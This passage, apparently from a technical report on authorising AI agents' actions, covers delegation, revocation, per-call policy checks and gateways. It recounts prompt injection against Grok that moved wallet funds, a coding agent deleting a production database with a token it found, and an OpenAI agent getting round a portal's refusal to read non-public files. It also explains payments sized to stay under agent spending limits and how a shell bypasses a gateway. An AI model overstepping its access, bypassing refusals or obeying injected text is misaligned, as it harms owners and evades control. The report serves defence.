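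VERA's rule doesn't suit every policy either. If the booking agent needed approval from both the scheduler and the travel agent, losing either approval should stop it. The graph also has to distinguish between permissions. Otherwise, an unrelated delegation from the travel agent could let the booking agent keep its access to Alice's money. For this reason, VERA's records include the resource, the action and any constraints.

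A service can check a revocation from signed evidence without contacting a central server. The check took about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents, and it runs when a revocation arrives, not at every tool call. But Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of revocations out of scope, so VERA can't help a service that hasn't yet received Alice's revocation.

### Work already under way

Revocation stops future requests, but the booking agent may already have sent the payment. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent changes the plan. The payment service then determines what Alice can recover. If it supports cancellation, the company may stop a pending charge. If it reports the status of requests, the company can at least learn whether the charge went through.

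The hardest case is a timeout, when the booking agent has sent a €240 payment and received no reply. If the scheduler treats the payment as failed and frees the money, another agent may book a second room. If it keeps the money reserved, useful work may stall indefinitely. Zhou and Zhang suggest keeping a record, shared across the whole workflow, that links each pending request to its permission and reserved money, and updating it as services report back.

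A refund can reverse the payment, but the venue will still have the names of the people who planned to attend the meeting. It therefore makes sense for the agent to check that it still has authority before it discloses information or takes any other irreversible step. The AIMS draft gives no procedure for a request already in transit when a revocation arrives.

### What remains unspecified

In October 2025, South listed handovers between agents among the critical future challenges, because chains of authorization lacked clear ways to narrow scope. He wanted the last service in a chain to be able to cryptographically verify the whole path back to the user. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues reported that no deployed protocol could do this, and that by the third or fourth handover nobody could prove which person had authorized which agent to take which action.

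They also noted that services have no shared vocabulary for scopes, so software often can't check whether a permission at one company is a subset of a permission at another. A server can determine that €240 is less than €300, but not whether "events.manage" at one company allows more than "calendar.write" at another.

Proposals published since then have made some progress:

- The actor profile by McGuinness gives chains a consistent format across three kinds of token. It leaves narrowing to local policy, and the current issuer doesn't independently verify the earlier agents in the chain.
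- The July AIMS draft recommends minimal scopes and narrower tokens between services, but doesn't require every handover to reduce authority.
- VERA has both sides sign each delegation, much as Otsuka and colleagues had suggested. It is a prototype, and it assumes that no organisation signs contradictory records.

The actor profile is probably the most useful of these in the short term, since companies could adopt it with their existing authorization servers. It wouldn't meet South's standard, because a dishonest server near the end of the chain could invent the earlier agents and the payment service would still receive a correctly signed token.

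Responsibility is also unsettled. If the booking agent belongs to another company and pays the wrong venue, the loss might fall on Alice's employer, the booking company or whoever ran the authorization server. Otsuka and colleagues found no production system that determines who is responsible, and no standard that would make the companies' logs consistent enough to settle the dispute afterwards.

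## When an authorised action should not happen

If the booking agent pays the wrong venue, every token in the chain may still be in order. Alice delegated the authority, each handover narrowed it, and €240 is below the limit. To find what went wrong, it helps to separate four questions about an agent's request:

- Identity: is the agent who it claims to be?
- Permission: is this kind of action permitted?
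- Purpose: does this action serve the task someone gave the agent?
- Effect: is the result acceptable?

An agent's identity, its permission to act, and the purpose and effect of its action each need different evidence. A service can check identity with a credential, and permission with a token and the service's own rules. To judge the purpose, someone has to know what the task was, and often other facts that are in neither the token nor the request. The effect depends on the circumstances at the time, and sometimes on people who had no part in the task.

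### A yes to one question and a no to the next

Alice's scheduler could present a genuine credential and then try to open the payroll file, which it has no permission to read. Ordinary access control handles this case well. If the scheduler instead deletes her meetings because of instructions in the supplier's invitation, its credential is still genuine and it has permission to delete them, but the deletions don't serve her purpose.

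Suppose Alice asks the agent to clear her Friday afternoon, and it cancels three meetings, including one with a job candidate who is already on the train. The agent did what she asked, with her permission, but the effect is bad. Alice would have made an exception if she had remembered the candidate.

An action can also be helpful but unauthorised. A thief with a stolen token might move Thursday's meeting to the hour Alice wanted. That would serve her purpose and do no harm, but it would still be a break-in. So a service can't skip the identity and permission checks just because an action looks helpful.

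### A $4,800 invoice

A company lets an agent pay supplier invoices of up to $10,000. A regular supplier delivers office chairs and prepares an invoice for $4,800. Before the invoice is emailed, someone with access to the supplier's mailbox changes the bank account on it from the supplier's real one, ending in 4471, to one ending in 9026. The agent matches the invoice to the order and sends a payment request.

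| Check | What the payment service finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | It belongs to the invoice agent and hasn't expired | Pass |
| Holder | The agent has the key the token is tied to | Pass |
| Audience | The token names this payment service | Pass |
| Scope | The token includes payments.create | Pass |
| Limit | $4,800 is below $10,000 | Pass |
| Order | The supplier, goods and amount match an open order | Pass |

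The $4,800 goes to account 9026. The company still owes the supplier $4,800, so unless the bank can recover the first payment, the chairs will cost $9,600.

The agent had a valid identity and permission to pay, but its task was to pay the supplier and the money went to someone else. The invoice contains no prompt injection, only the wrong account number. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that this sort of attack works against a recent defence that hides untrusted parts of a web page from the agent. Data that looks trustworthy can still steer the model, and an agent that pays invoices needs a source for the bank details.

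A lower limit wouldn't help much. With a limit of $4,500, a person would have to review this invoice and every genuine invoice above that amount, and the forger could wait for an invoice of $4,400. Some attackers already ask for sums that a typical limit would allow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes planted web content with instructions to pay a fixed $5,000, half of what this agent may spend.

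The security company Zscaler found websites that asked agents for only $1 to $5. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects the attackers chose those amounts to stay within agents' spending limits. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received some money but never the exact amount the website requested, so there is no good evidence that an agent outside Zscaler's tests has paid.

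Limits do cap the loss. If the company limits only the size of each payment, ten altered invoices like this one would cost it $48,000. If it also sets a daily limit of $20,000, the agent could pay at most four of them in a day, for a total of $19,200.

A different rule would have blocked the payment by letting the agent pay only into the account on the supplier's record. But suppliers sometimes change banks and their records have to be updated, so the forger could send an email announcing a new account. If the agent can update supplier records as well as pay invoices, the forger can still steal the money, through two permitted actions instead of one. The rule protects the company only if someone confirms account details through a source the forger can't reach, such as a call to a phone number the company already had.

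Even a payment to the right account can cause harm. Suppose the company has $6,000 in the bank and owes $3,000 in wages tomorrow. If the agent pays the genuine invoice today, $1,200 remains and the company can't pay its staff.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Invented examples are easy to arrange so that exactly one thing goes wrong. Real incidents are messier.

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to their accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records. In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens from that connection. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves exported large volumes of data from many companies' accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords and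 keys to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The thieves had also taken refresh tokens, which a client uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Short-lived access tokens offer little protection against someone who can keep renewing them.

Identity failed here because Salesforce accepted Drift's tokens from a program that wasn't Drift. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Better identity would probably have helped a great deal. Tying each token to a private key held by Drift would have made it useless elsewhere, unless the thieves could also have taken the keys from the same place. Narrower permissions might also have reduced the loss, since probably few website chat agents need to export a company's support cases in bulk.

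### A public post that moved money

In May 2026, an attacker took money from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on X, without stealing a credential. The wallet worked with Bankrbot, an automated trading bot that watched public posts for commands. The attacker posted a disguised message. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok reportedly translated it into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as a command to transfer tokens. The original message is gone, so CryptoSlate relied on other people's descriptions of it.

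OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, gives the value as $150,000 to $200,000. Headlines in the AI Incident Database give either $150,000 or $200,000.

The reply really did come from Grok's account, so there was no identity failure, and a cryptographic signature would only have made the command look more reliable. It is less clear whether Grok had permission to order the transfer. CryptoSlate discusses a claim that an NFT, a kind of digital collectible, played a part in the wallet's access, but treats this as only part of the explanation. The clear failure was one of purpose, because Grok was helping a stranger decode a message and no one responsible for the wallet had asked for a transfer. Grok was a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, and Bankrbot carried out the transfer.

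Proof of who was behind the command might have stopped this transfer, but better proof of which agent was speaking would not have. Alice's calendar service gets a token showing that she approved the agent's access, whereas Bankrbot seems to have acted on a public post with no comparable evidence that the wallet's owner had approved the transfer. That approval would also have to cover the particular transfer, because a standing approval for all transfers would let the same command through.

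### A deleted database with no attacker

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the live database its customers depend on and the backups stored on the same system. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The agent deleted them with a single request to the cloud provider, Railway, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

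OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misunderstanding of a routine task. A short news item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, adds that the agent had found a mismatch between credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had come across, which gave more access than the company had realised. The company eventually recovered its data. Some of these details come from the agent's own explanation, which isn't a reliable record of why it acted.

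Railway received a valid token that allowed the deletion, so its rules permitted it, but PocketOS would have refused if asked. The deletion was also unjustified in its purpose and effect, because repairing a credential mismatch didn't require destroying the company's data.

Better identity checks might have prevented the deletion, but almost by luck. If Railway had tied the token to the key of the program it was meant for, the coding agent probably couldn't have used it. But if PocketOS had issued the agent its own token with the same permissions, the deletion would have gone through under the agent's own name. Narrower permissions would have been a more dependable defence. Backups that the token couldn't reach would also have made the deletion easy to undo.

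### The agent that would not take no for an answer

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a research task about public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that this was part of an internal capability evaluation. The agent visited a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused it some information, the agent got around the refusal and read files that weren't public.

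Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, quotes OpenAI's notification email as saying that the agent had used the portal's public interface "without a private account or password". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend".

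The agent exceeded its permission rather than its task. It had been asked for information about medical spending and was trying to get it, so a check that compared each step only with the request might have let it continue. Any sensible person who sets a research task means research by lawful methods, but permission rules exist partly so that people don't have to repeat such conditions in every request.

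An agent needs permission from the service it uses as well as from its operator. OpenAI had set this agent to do research on the internet, but Services Australia, which runs the portal, hadn't allowed the public to read those files.

Better identity would probably not have prevented the breach, because the agent got in without any account or credential, but it might have shortened the aftermath. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that investigators will examine why the government's systems failed to detect the intrusion. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It did so by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff didn't check until the following afternoon. If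 the agent's requests had carried a signed name and someone had been monitoring the log, the agency could have traced them to OpenAI itself.

The table gives the answers for all five cases, including the invented invoice.

| Case | Identity | Permission | Purpose | Effect | Could better agent identity have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered invoice | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Salesloft Drift | No | Yes, for Drift | No | No | Probably |
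| Grok and Bankrbot | Yes | Apparently | No | No | No |
| PocketOS | Someone else's token | Yes, by accident | No | No | Possibly |
| Medicare portal | No credential used | No | Yes, read narrowly | No | No |

Every entry under "effect" is "no", which isn't surprising because harmless mistakes are rarely reported in the news. These incidents show that each failure can happen, but not how common it is.

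### Whether better rules would close the gap

One view is that most of these failures are just incomplete authorization. Moto of West AI Labs (2026) argues in *The Authorization Layer Is Still Missing* that current systems approve a session or a scope when they should approve each call. For instance, a session may let an agent query a sales database even though no one has decided whether it should see everyone's deals or only its user's.

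Moto wants the decision to take account of several things that a credential leaves out:

- the exact function and its arguments, so that an agent may query a database but not delete customer tables
- how much authority one agent passes to another
- how sensitive the data is
- the circumstances, such as whether a trading agent wants to place an order at 3 a.m. with no human supervisor online

On this view, the technical parts already exist, and the remaining work of putting a policy check between the agent and the tool is hard but ordinary. In March 2026, Moto knew of no production system that ran such a check before each call.

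The incidents largely support this argument. PocketOS could have required a person to approve any deletion of production data. A rule against transfers to unfamiliar wallets might have stopped Bankrbot, and a limit on bulk exports would have slowed the thieves at Salesforce. For the invoice, comparing two account numbers would have been enough. However, the right rule is much easier to think of after reading about the incident.

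Otsuka and colleagues call it a "category error" to assume that an action is right because all the cryptography behind it is correct. Their example is an agent hijacked through prompt injection. It runs inside a hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. That proof is still accurate after the hijacking, because the code hasn't changed. The agent can also prove mathematically that it has permission to read a database, and then use that permission to steal the data. This can happen without any malfunction, because no part of the system was built to judge why the agent acted.

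Otsuka and colleagues consider two methods that come closer to verifying an agent's reasons for acting. Agent Behavioral Contracts attach rules to an agent's identity, and software enforces them while the agent runs. A contract might forbid payments above a certain amount, but an agent could obey every clause and still pursue the wrong goal. SVIP uses a model's internal calculations to confirm that a particular model produced an output. This can reveal a substituted model, but not whether someone has manipulated the genuine one. Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether cryptography could ever prove intent, and suggest that human oversight may have to take over where meaning matters most.

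Part of this disagreement is about what "authorization" means. Moto defines it as deciding whether a specific action should go ahead, given everything known about the context. That definition already covers the action's purpose and effect, so a failure to consider them means the authorization was incomplete. OAuth's scopes are much narrower, and someone who has those in mind will naturally say that authorization can't determine whether an action should go ahead.

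If a service has exactly the same information about two requests when it receives them, any set of rules it uses will allow both or refuse both. When one request should go ahead and the other shouldn't, the service will therefore get one of them wrong.

Two requests to delete Alice's Friday meeting have the same agent, token, meeting and time, but Alice asked for one and the supplier's hidden text caused the other. The company's calendar rules can't distinguish them, however detailed they are, unless their input, x, also includes what Alice asked for.

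Supporters of finer rules can reasonably reply that the missing fact can be added. With the supplier's account number on record, the service can tell the good payment from the bad one without knowing the agent's intentions. Companies control human clerks in much the same way, with approved payees and second signatures.

Even a perfect test of intent would have missed the altered invoice, because the agent sincerely meant to pay the supplier. The agent at PocketOS also seems to have been trying to fix a problem. In both cases, the harm came from a difference between what the agent was trying to do and what its action did, so proof of good intentions wouldn't have helped. This is a weakness in putting intent at the centre of the problem, as Otsuka and colleagues do, although their hijacked agent remains a real difficulty.

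Their best reply is that someone has to know in advance which fact to add. That is possible for invoices, because companies have paid them for centuries and know the usual frauds. It is much harder for an agent with a task like "research medical spending" or "fix the test environment", where each step depends on the result of the last one. Rules that sorted every possible step into right and wrong would nearly describe how to do the whole job, so a company that could write them would have little need for an agent that chooses its own steps.

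The added fact also has to come from a source that neither the attacker nor the model can change. If the agent itself reports what Alice wanted, a hijacked agent can report that she wanted the deletions. Dantuluri and Sundi describe work on deriving permissions from the user's request, which is one attempt to get that fact from a better source.

Finer rules therefore seem to solve most of the problem for narrow, repetitive work, where the rules depend on only a few facts and someone independent can record them. They seem much weaker for open-ended tasks, which are a large part of why people want agents. Even for these tasks, rules can forbid the worst outcomes, such as deleting a production database, though they don't determine whether each smaller step makes sense.

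### What identity still contributes

Identity is still useful, partly because it provides attribution. If the invoice agent has its own name, the company can find every payment the agent made and look for others to account 9026. But the record can mislead if someone else uses the agent's credential. At Salesforce, the thieves used stolen tokens to act through Drift's connection, so customers had to look for the thieves' activity among actions recorded as Drift's. The thieves deleted some traces of their queries, but Larsen and colleagues report that the logs survived.

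The second benefit is that access can be revoked. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens for the connection, which blocked access through it without closing anyone's Salesforce account. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft asked customers in an alert that day to reconnect the two services, so that their old tokens would stop working, but didn't mention that anyone had stolen them. By then the thieves had been using the tokens for up to twelve days. The first round of revocation also missed the tokens for Drift's email connection. On 28 August, investigators confirmed that the thieves had taken those too, and Google revoked them.

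The email tokens also show how a narrow grant limits damage. The thieves could use them to reach only the mailboxes specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

Dantuluri and Sundi measured a similar effect in 2,000 simulated handovers, in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with a broad, unbound token, but an average of only 1.5 with a narrow token tied to it. The ratio means little because they chose the size of the environment. With the narrow token, however, the number of actions the sub-agent could take no longer grew with the environment, though it never reached zero. For the invoice agent, the one action left might be the payment to account 9026.

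Many companies don't yet have even these benefits. In a 2026 Gravitee survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having independent identities, while 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys and so couldn't trace or cut off an individual agent.

Finer rules also depend on identity. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that a policy engine can apply its rules correctly to a forged or stolen credential and still authorise the wrong party. A careful rule about what the company's invoice agent may pay gives little protection if any program can impersonate that agent.

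## Checking each action before it runs

The invoice agent has a genuine credential, a valid token and a matching order, so the company's last chance to stop the $4,800 payment to account 9026 is when the agent sends the request. A runtime decision is a choice about whether to allow a specific action, with its actual arguments, at the time of the request.

A policy enforcement point intercepts the agent's tool call, holds it, and sends the details to a policy decision point. The decision point applies the organisation's rules to the agent, the user, the action, its arguments and the circumstances. If it allows the call, the enforcement point passes the call to the tool. Otherwise, the enforcement point blocks it. Because the rules are separate from the tools, the organisation can change a rule without rewriting every tool.

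*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), treats the tool call as the basic unit of authorization. The review counts reads as well as writes, since looking up a customer's record needs permission even though it changes nothing.

### Two conditions for a reliable check

Classical access control requires that every call pass through the check, which is known as complete mediation, and that the program under control be unable to alter the check. Complete mediation goes back at least to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder.

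An agent with a shell can easily break the first condition. Suppose the invoice agent reaches its payment tool through a gateway but can also run commands on its own machine. The model could write a command that sends the same payment straight to the payment service, as happened with the built-in tools in the *aiAuthZ* tests. *aiAuthZ* offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- a program that scans the agent's settings and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's
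- a closed network whose only way out is through the gateway
- secrets that stay on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after approving it

With the third remedy, the model's command would reach the payment service without a key, and the service would reject it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for a proxy between agents and MCP servers, blocks the same route at the servers. They accept connections only from the proxy, which proves its workload identity with mutual TLS. Workload identity of the kind in the AIMS draft lets a tool reject callers that haven't gone through the check. But neither measure protects things the shell can reach without a credential, such as files on the agent's own disk.

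To meet the second condition, the rules have to be stored where the agent can't change them. *aiAuthZ* keeps them on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, because an attacker who takes over the agent's process also controls any permission prompt inside it.

The model still writes the arguments, so a safe rule treats every argument as unverified. If a rule accepted an argument such as "account_verified: true", the model could pass the check just by including it.

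*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the instruction's source, either the principal or content the agent retrieved, to the decision point's inputs. This could distinguish Alice's request from her supplier's hidden text. However, ordinary code rather than the model would have to track the source, because a manipulated model could report the wrong one.

### A decision about the $4,800 invoice

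The OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API standardises the messages between a policy enforcement point and a policy decision point. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), the final version from January, divides a request into a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. It leaves the policy language to each decision point, much as the AIMS draft leaves policy to each organisation.

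Suppose an accounts clerk has given the invoice agent its job. With invented names for the tool and fields, the enforcement point might send this:

```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "user",
    "id": "clerk@acme.example"
  },
  "action": {
    "name": "create_payment",
    "properties": { "amount": 4800, "currency": "USD" }
  },
  "resource": {
    "type": "bank_account",
    "id": "account-9026"
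  },
  "context": {
    "agent": "spiffe://acme/agents/invoices",
    "supplier": "chair-supplier",
    "order": "PO-1182",
    "time": "2026-09-01T10:15:00Z"
  }
}
```

The rule could be written in any policy language. In plain words it might be:

```text
Allow create_payment if
  the agent is the invoice agent, working for an accounts clerk
  and the amount is at most 10,000 USD
  and the order is open and matches the supplier and amount
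  and the account is the one on the supplier's record
Otherwise deny
```

The last condition fails, because the supplier's record contains account 4471. The decision point answers:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "reason_admin": { "403": "Account differs from supplier record" }
  }
}
```

The enforcement point must block the call if the answer is "false". An error in evaluating a particular request also counts as a denial. Even if the answer is "true", the enforcement point may refuse the call if it doesn't understand the extra information that comes with the answer.

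The request doesn't contain the account on record, so the decision point has to look it up. Gazitt and colleagues note that many decision points keep no data and rely on the enforcement point to send everything they need. The enforcement point must then fetch the record itself rather than ask the agent for the correct account. The agent could copy the number from the invoice, and the rule would then compare the invoice's number, 9026, with itself. Baran (2026), in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, points out that AuthZEN deliberately leaves open where the facts come from and where the enforcement point sits.

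Two companies could also arrange the same request differently. The example above puts the user in the subject and the agent in the context, as the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ* does. *MCP authorization standards*, from the policy software vendor Cerbos, treats both as the subject. A rule written for one layout won't find the agent in the other.

COAZ is an attempt to solve this for MCP tools. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) defines a standard way to turn a tool call and its parameters into an AuthZEN request. For the payment tool, a mapping would make the "account" parameter the resource's identifier. Gateways could then build requests for many tools without custom code for each one.

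According to slides from the MCP Dev Summit (2026), the tool's author declares the mapping and the server delivers it with the list of tools. This saves companies work, but a malicious tool's author could map a dangerous call to a harmless-looking action such as "read". A gateway would be safer if it used only mappings that someone at the company had reviewed.

Mappings and rules also need maintenance. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The old rule would still approve the call, despite the new disclosure. They propose writing an "effect contract" that describes everything a tool may read, send or change, which a company would compare between versions of the tool. A contract could miss a disclosure if it is incomplete, or block useful work if it is too broad.

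### Scopes, detailed requests and rules

An OAuth scope is a fixed label, such as payments.create. Rich Authorization Requests, or RFC 9396, let an OAuth client describe the access it wants in a structured object instead. Each object has a type, and each type can define its own fields. For the genuine invoice, an agent might ask for:

```json
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["create"],
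  "identifier": "account-4471",
  "max_amount": "4800 USD"
}
```

The authorization server can show these details to the clerk for approval and attach them to the token. A payment service that enforced them would refuse a payment to account 9026 if the approved details named a different account. But the agent writes the request, and it read 9026 on the altered invoice, so it would ask to pay that account. A clerk who checked the request against the same invoice would approve it.

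| Limit | OAuth scope | Rich authorization request | Per-call rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may create payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At most $10,000 per payment | Only with a special scope | Yes | Yes |
| Only to account 4471 | Impractical for many accounts | Yes, if known in advance | Yes |
| Only to the account now on the supplier's record | No | No, the token keeps the earlier value | Yes |
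| At most $20,000 today across all agents | No | Can state the limit but not count payments | Yes, with a shared total |

A rule can take the token's scope and details as inputs, so the three can work together. They also apply at different times. IETF's *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (September 2026 draft) covers a decision made before the authorization server issues a token. The decision point may narrow what the server issues but never broaden it. The draft leaves the later check, when an agent uses the token, to AuthZEN's ordinary procedure.

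A per-call rule is harder to run because a decision point has to be available for every call, whereas a service can check a signed token's scope by itself. Simultaneous requests can also break the daily limit. Suppose $4,000 of the $20,000 remains and two agents each ask to pay $3,000 at the same moment. If the system checks both requests before it records either payment, it will approve both. Zhou and Zhang therefore require the system to check the limit and reserve the money in one indivisible step.

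Information can also be lost between a rule and a token. Zhou and Zhang state the requirement for avoiding this as:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

A company's controls must not allow anything its approved policy forbids. P is the policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks the company uses to implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those controls actually allow. α describes those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits.

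Suppose the policy permits payments only to accounts on record, but the company implements it with a token that grants only payments.create, and nothing else is checked. The system would then allow a payment to account 9026, which isn't on record, even though the policy forbids it. The payment service can verify the token correctly and still break the policy, because the token doesn't contain the restriction on accounts. Either the service has to receive that restriction, or an enforcement point has to apply it before the request reaches the service.

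### A broker that narrows authority

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, which both issues tokens and enforces their restrictions, is about 160 lines of Python and uses no language model. At each handover, it issues a token that permits less than the previous one and works only for the receiving workload. Before each tool call, it checks that the token's signature is valid, that the token hasn't been revoked, that the right workload is presenting it, and that the call satisfies every restriction.

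For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a runtime that imitates common practice. All its agents share one broad token, and the model decides whether an action is allowed. Each of their four attacks succeeded against this runtime and failed against the broker. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, including attempts to remove a restriction or use a child of a revoked token.

It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens either, but that is weak evidence because guessing a valid HMAC code is so unlikely that any correct implementation should accept none. A compromised sub-agent could take a mean of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions. This result is more useful evidence because it tests what happens when an attacker holds a valid token.

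Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a token took about 5.4 microseconds. A model call takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, so the check adds almost no delay. Checking the invoice would take longer because the decision point would also have to look up the supplier's record, probably over a network. The broker also represents each action as just a tool and a resource, and a real enforcement point would first have to translate the agent's call into that form correctly.

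The tests used only synthetic scenarios and no live model. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't released the broker's code or connected it to any of the four frameworks they examined. They also work for a company that sells a related product. Their tests are good evidence that the design is sound, but can't show how often the broker would block useful work or how hard it would be to maintain.

### A gateway that checks who is asking

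*aiAuthZ*, from July 2026, addresses an attacker who can put any text into the model's context, including emails, tool results and messages from other agents. The attacker may also replay a user's old messages or try to take over someone else's session. The design assumes that the gateway can be trusted and that users' secret keys stay secret. It isn't meant to stop the model from being fooled, or an agent's owner from doing something destructive that they have permission to do.

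The gateway works in two stages:

1. The user's software signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a fingerprint of the message, a number that works only once, and the time.
2. The gateway verifies the signature, by default within a window of 300 seconds, and makes that message the session's active message.
3. Every tool call must include the active message's identifier, so the gateway knows whose permissions apply.
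4. The gateway then checks whether that user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments satisfy the rules, and whether the user has exceeded a rate limit.

The first stage, steps 1 and 2, establishes who is asking, and the second stage applies that person's permissions. A claim in an email that the owner has approved a transfer has no effect, because permission depends on a valid signature, which the email lacks.

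The tests used 15 models and eight attack scenarios based on *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers tried to misuse live agents. Among the models that completed every scenario, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway, no dangerous call got through for any model. The setup nearly guaranteed this, because the gateway treated every caller as a non-owner and its policy allowed only owners to use the dangerous tools. As *aiAuthZ* acknowledges, the useful result is that safety no longer depended on which model was running.

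Comparing the complete gateway with partial designs is more informative. On nine cases from the same exercise, the complete gateway blocked all nine, rules about arguments alone blocked four, and delegation tokens alone blocked none. In the five cases that the argument rules missed, the attacker used a tool that the owner also needed, so a rule that didn't check who was asking would have had to allow both or refuse both. However, the partial designs were simplified imitations of two other systems, so the scores don't show how well the originals would do.

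Knowing who is asking doesn't help with the altered invoice, because the agent is working for the right clerk. Only the rules about arguments could stop that payment. *aiAuthZ* tested a rule much like the one for the invoice, allowing payments only to known payees. The test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads. Across two models, the rule blocked all seven tool calls that would have served the attacker. Neither model completed an attack even without the gateway, so the benefit was small.

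The rule blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee, so the share of ordinary tasks that each model completed fell from 100% to 80%. If that one payment accounts for the whole drop, there were only five ordinary tasks, which is too few to reliably estimate how often the rule would block genuine payments at a company.

*aiAuthZ* reports that each decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds. That figure seems to cover only the gateway's computation, not the time needed to reach a separate machine. A competing system that consults a cloud service had a reported median of 53 milliseconds. Even that is short compared with the model calls in these tests, which took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

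### Handling a denial

A company can send an unusual payment, such as the blocked first payment, to a person for review. This is better than loosening the rule, because account 9026 would then pass too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes review as the decision point's third possible answer, but AuthZEN itself has only "true" and "false".

*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a June draft, would let a decision point mark a denial as "requestable". The enforcement point could then request approval and track the request. If someone approved the payment, the enforcement point would have to query the decision point again before letting it through. This second check matters because hours may have passed, and the order could be closed or the money spent.

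*Mandato* holds the call until the reviewer answers, and shows the reviewer the call and the rule that triggered the review. For the invoice, the clerk would see that 9026 isn't the account on record, which is much more useful than just being asked whether to pay $4,800. But if the clerk relied on the same altered invoice to approve the payment, the clerk would make the same mistake as the agent.

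### What happens when the check itself fails

A single gateway can become a single point of failure. If it goes down and the enforcement point blocks every call, all the company's agents stop. If the enforcement point lets calls through instead, an attacker has a reason to take the gateway down. *Mandato* blocks calls, which is safer for payments, though a company might accept the risk of letting them through for a tool that only reads public web pages.

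*aiAuthZ* acknowledges that an attacker with full control of the gateway defeats its design. Keeping all secrets on the gateway is the strongest remedy for the shell, but it also makes the gateway more valuable to attack. Running several copies of the gateway protects against an outage, but if the copies don't share their record of used numbers, one may accept a message that another has already accepted.

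*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues for deciding at one central point whether to allow each action. In many companies, the firewall, login system, device check and data filter each decide separately, using only part of the information. A central decision point could use information about the agent's purpose, the people it acts for and what it has already done in the session. The other systems would then enforce its decision.

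This is a good reason to combine the information, but a weaker reason to remove every other check. The payment service could obey the central decision point and also keep its own $10,000 limit. An attacker who took over the decision point would then still face that limit.

### What different checks can see

Zhou and Zhang's survey divides agent access control into four families: setting policies, identity and delegation, enforcing rules on actions, and tracking how information flows. The broker belongs mainly to identity and delegation, while *aiAuthZ* combines identity with rules on actions. Other systems in the survey place the check elsewhere, and the facts available about an invoice payment differ with each location.

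Progent checks a tool's name and arguments, so it could compare account 9026 with a list of approved accounts. ToolFence also checks where sensitive arguments come from. It could require account numbers to come from the supplier database and never from an email attachment.

Some frauds use more than one permitted call, such as one to change the supplier's account on record to 9026 and another to pay the invoice. SEAgent and VIGIL examine relationships between calls, so they could refuse a payment that follows a change to the same supplier's account if nobody has confirmed the change. This works only if the monitor sees both calls.

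A check on tool calls may also miss what a tool does internally. ceLLMate intercepts the web requests a browser agent sends, so it could catch a payment made by clicking through the bank's website. But web requests aren't labeled as payments, so someone has to specify which ones are.

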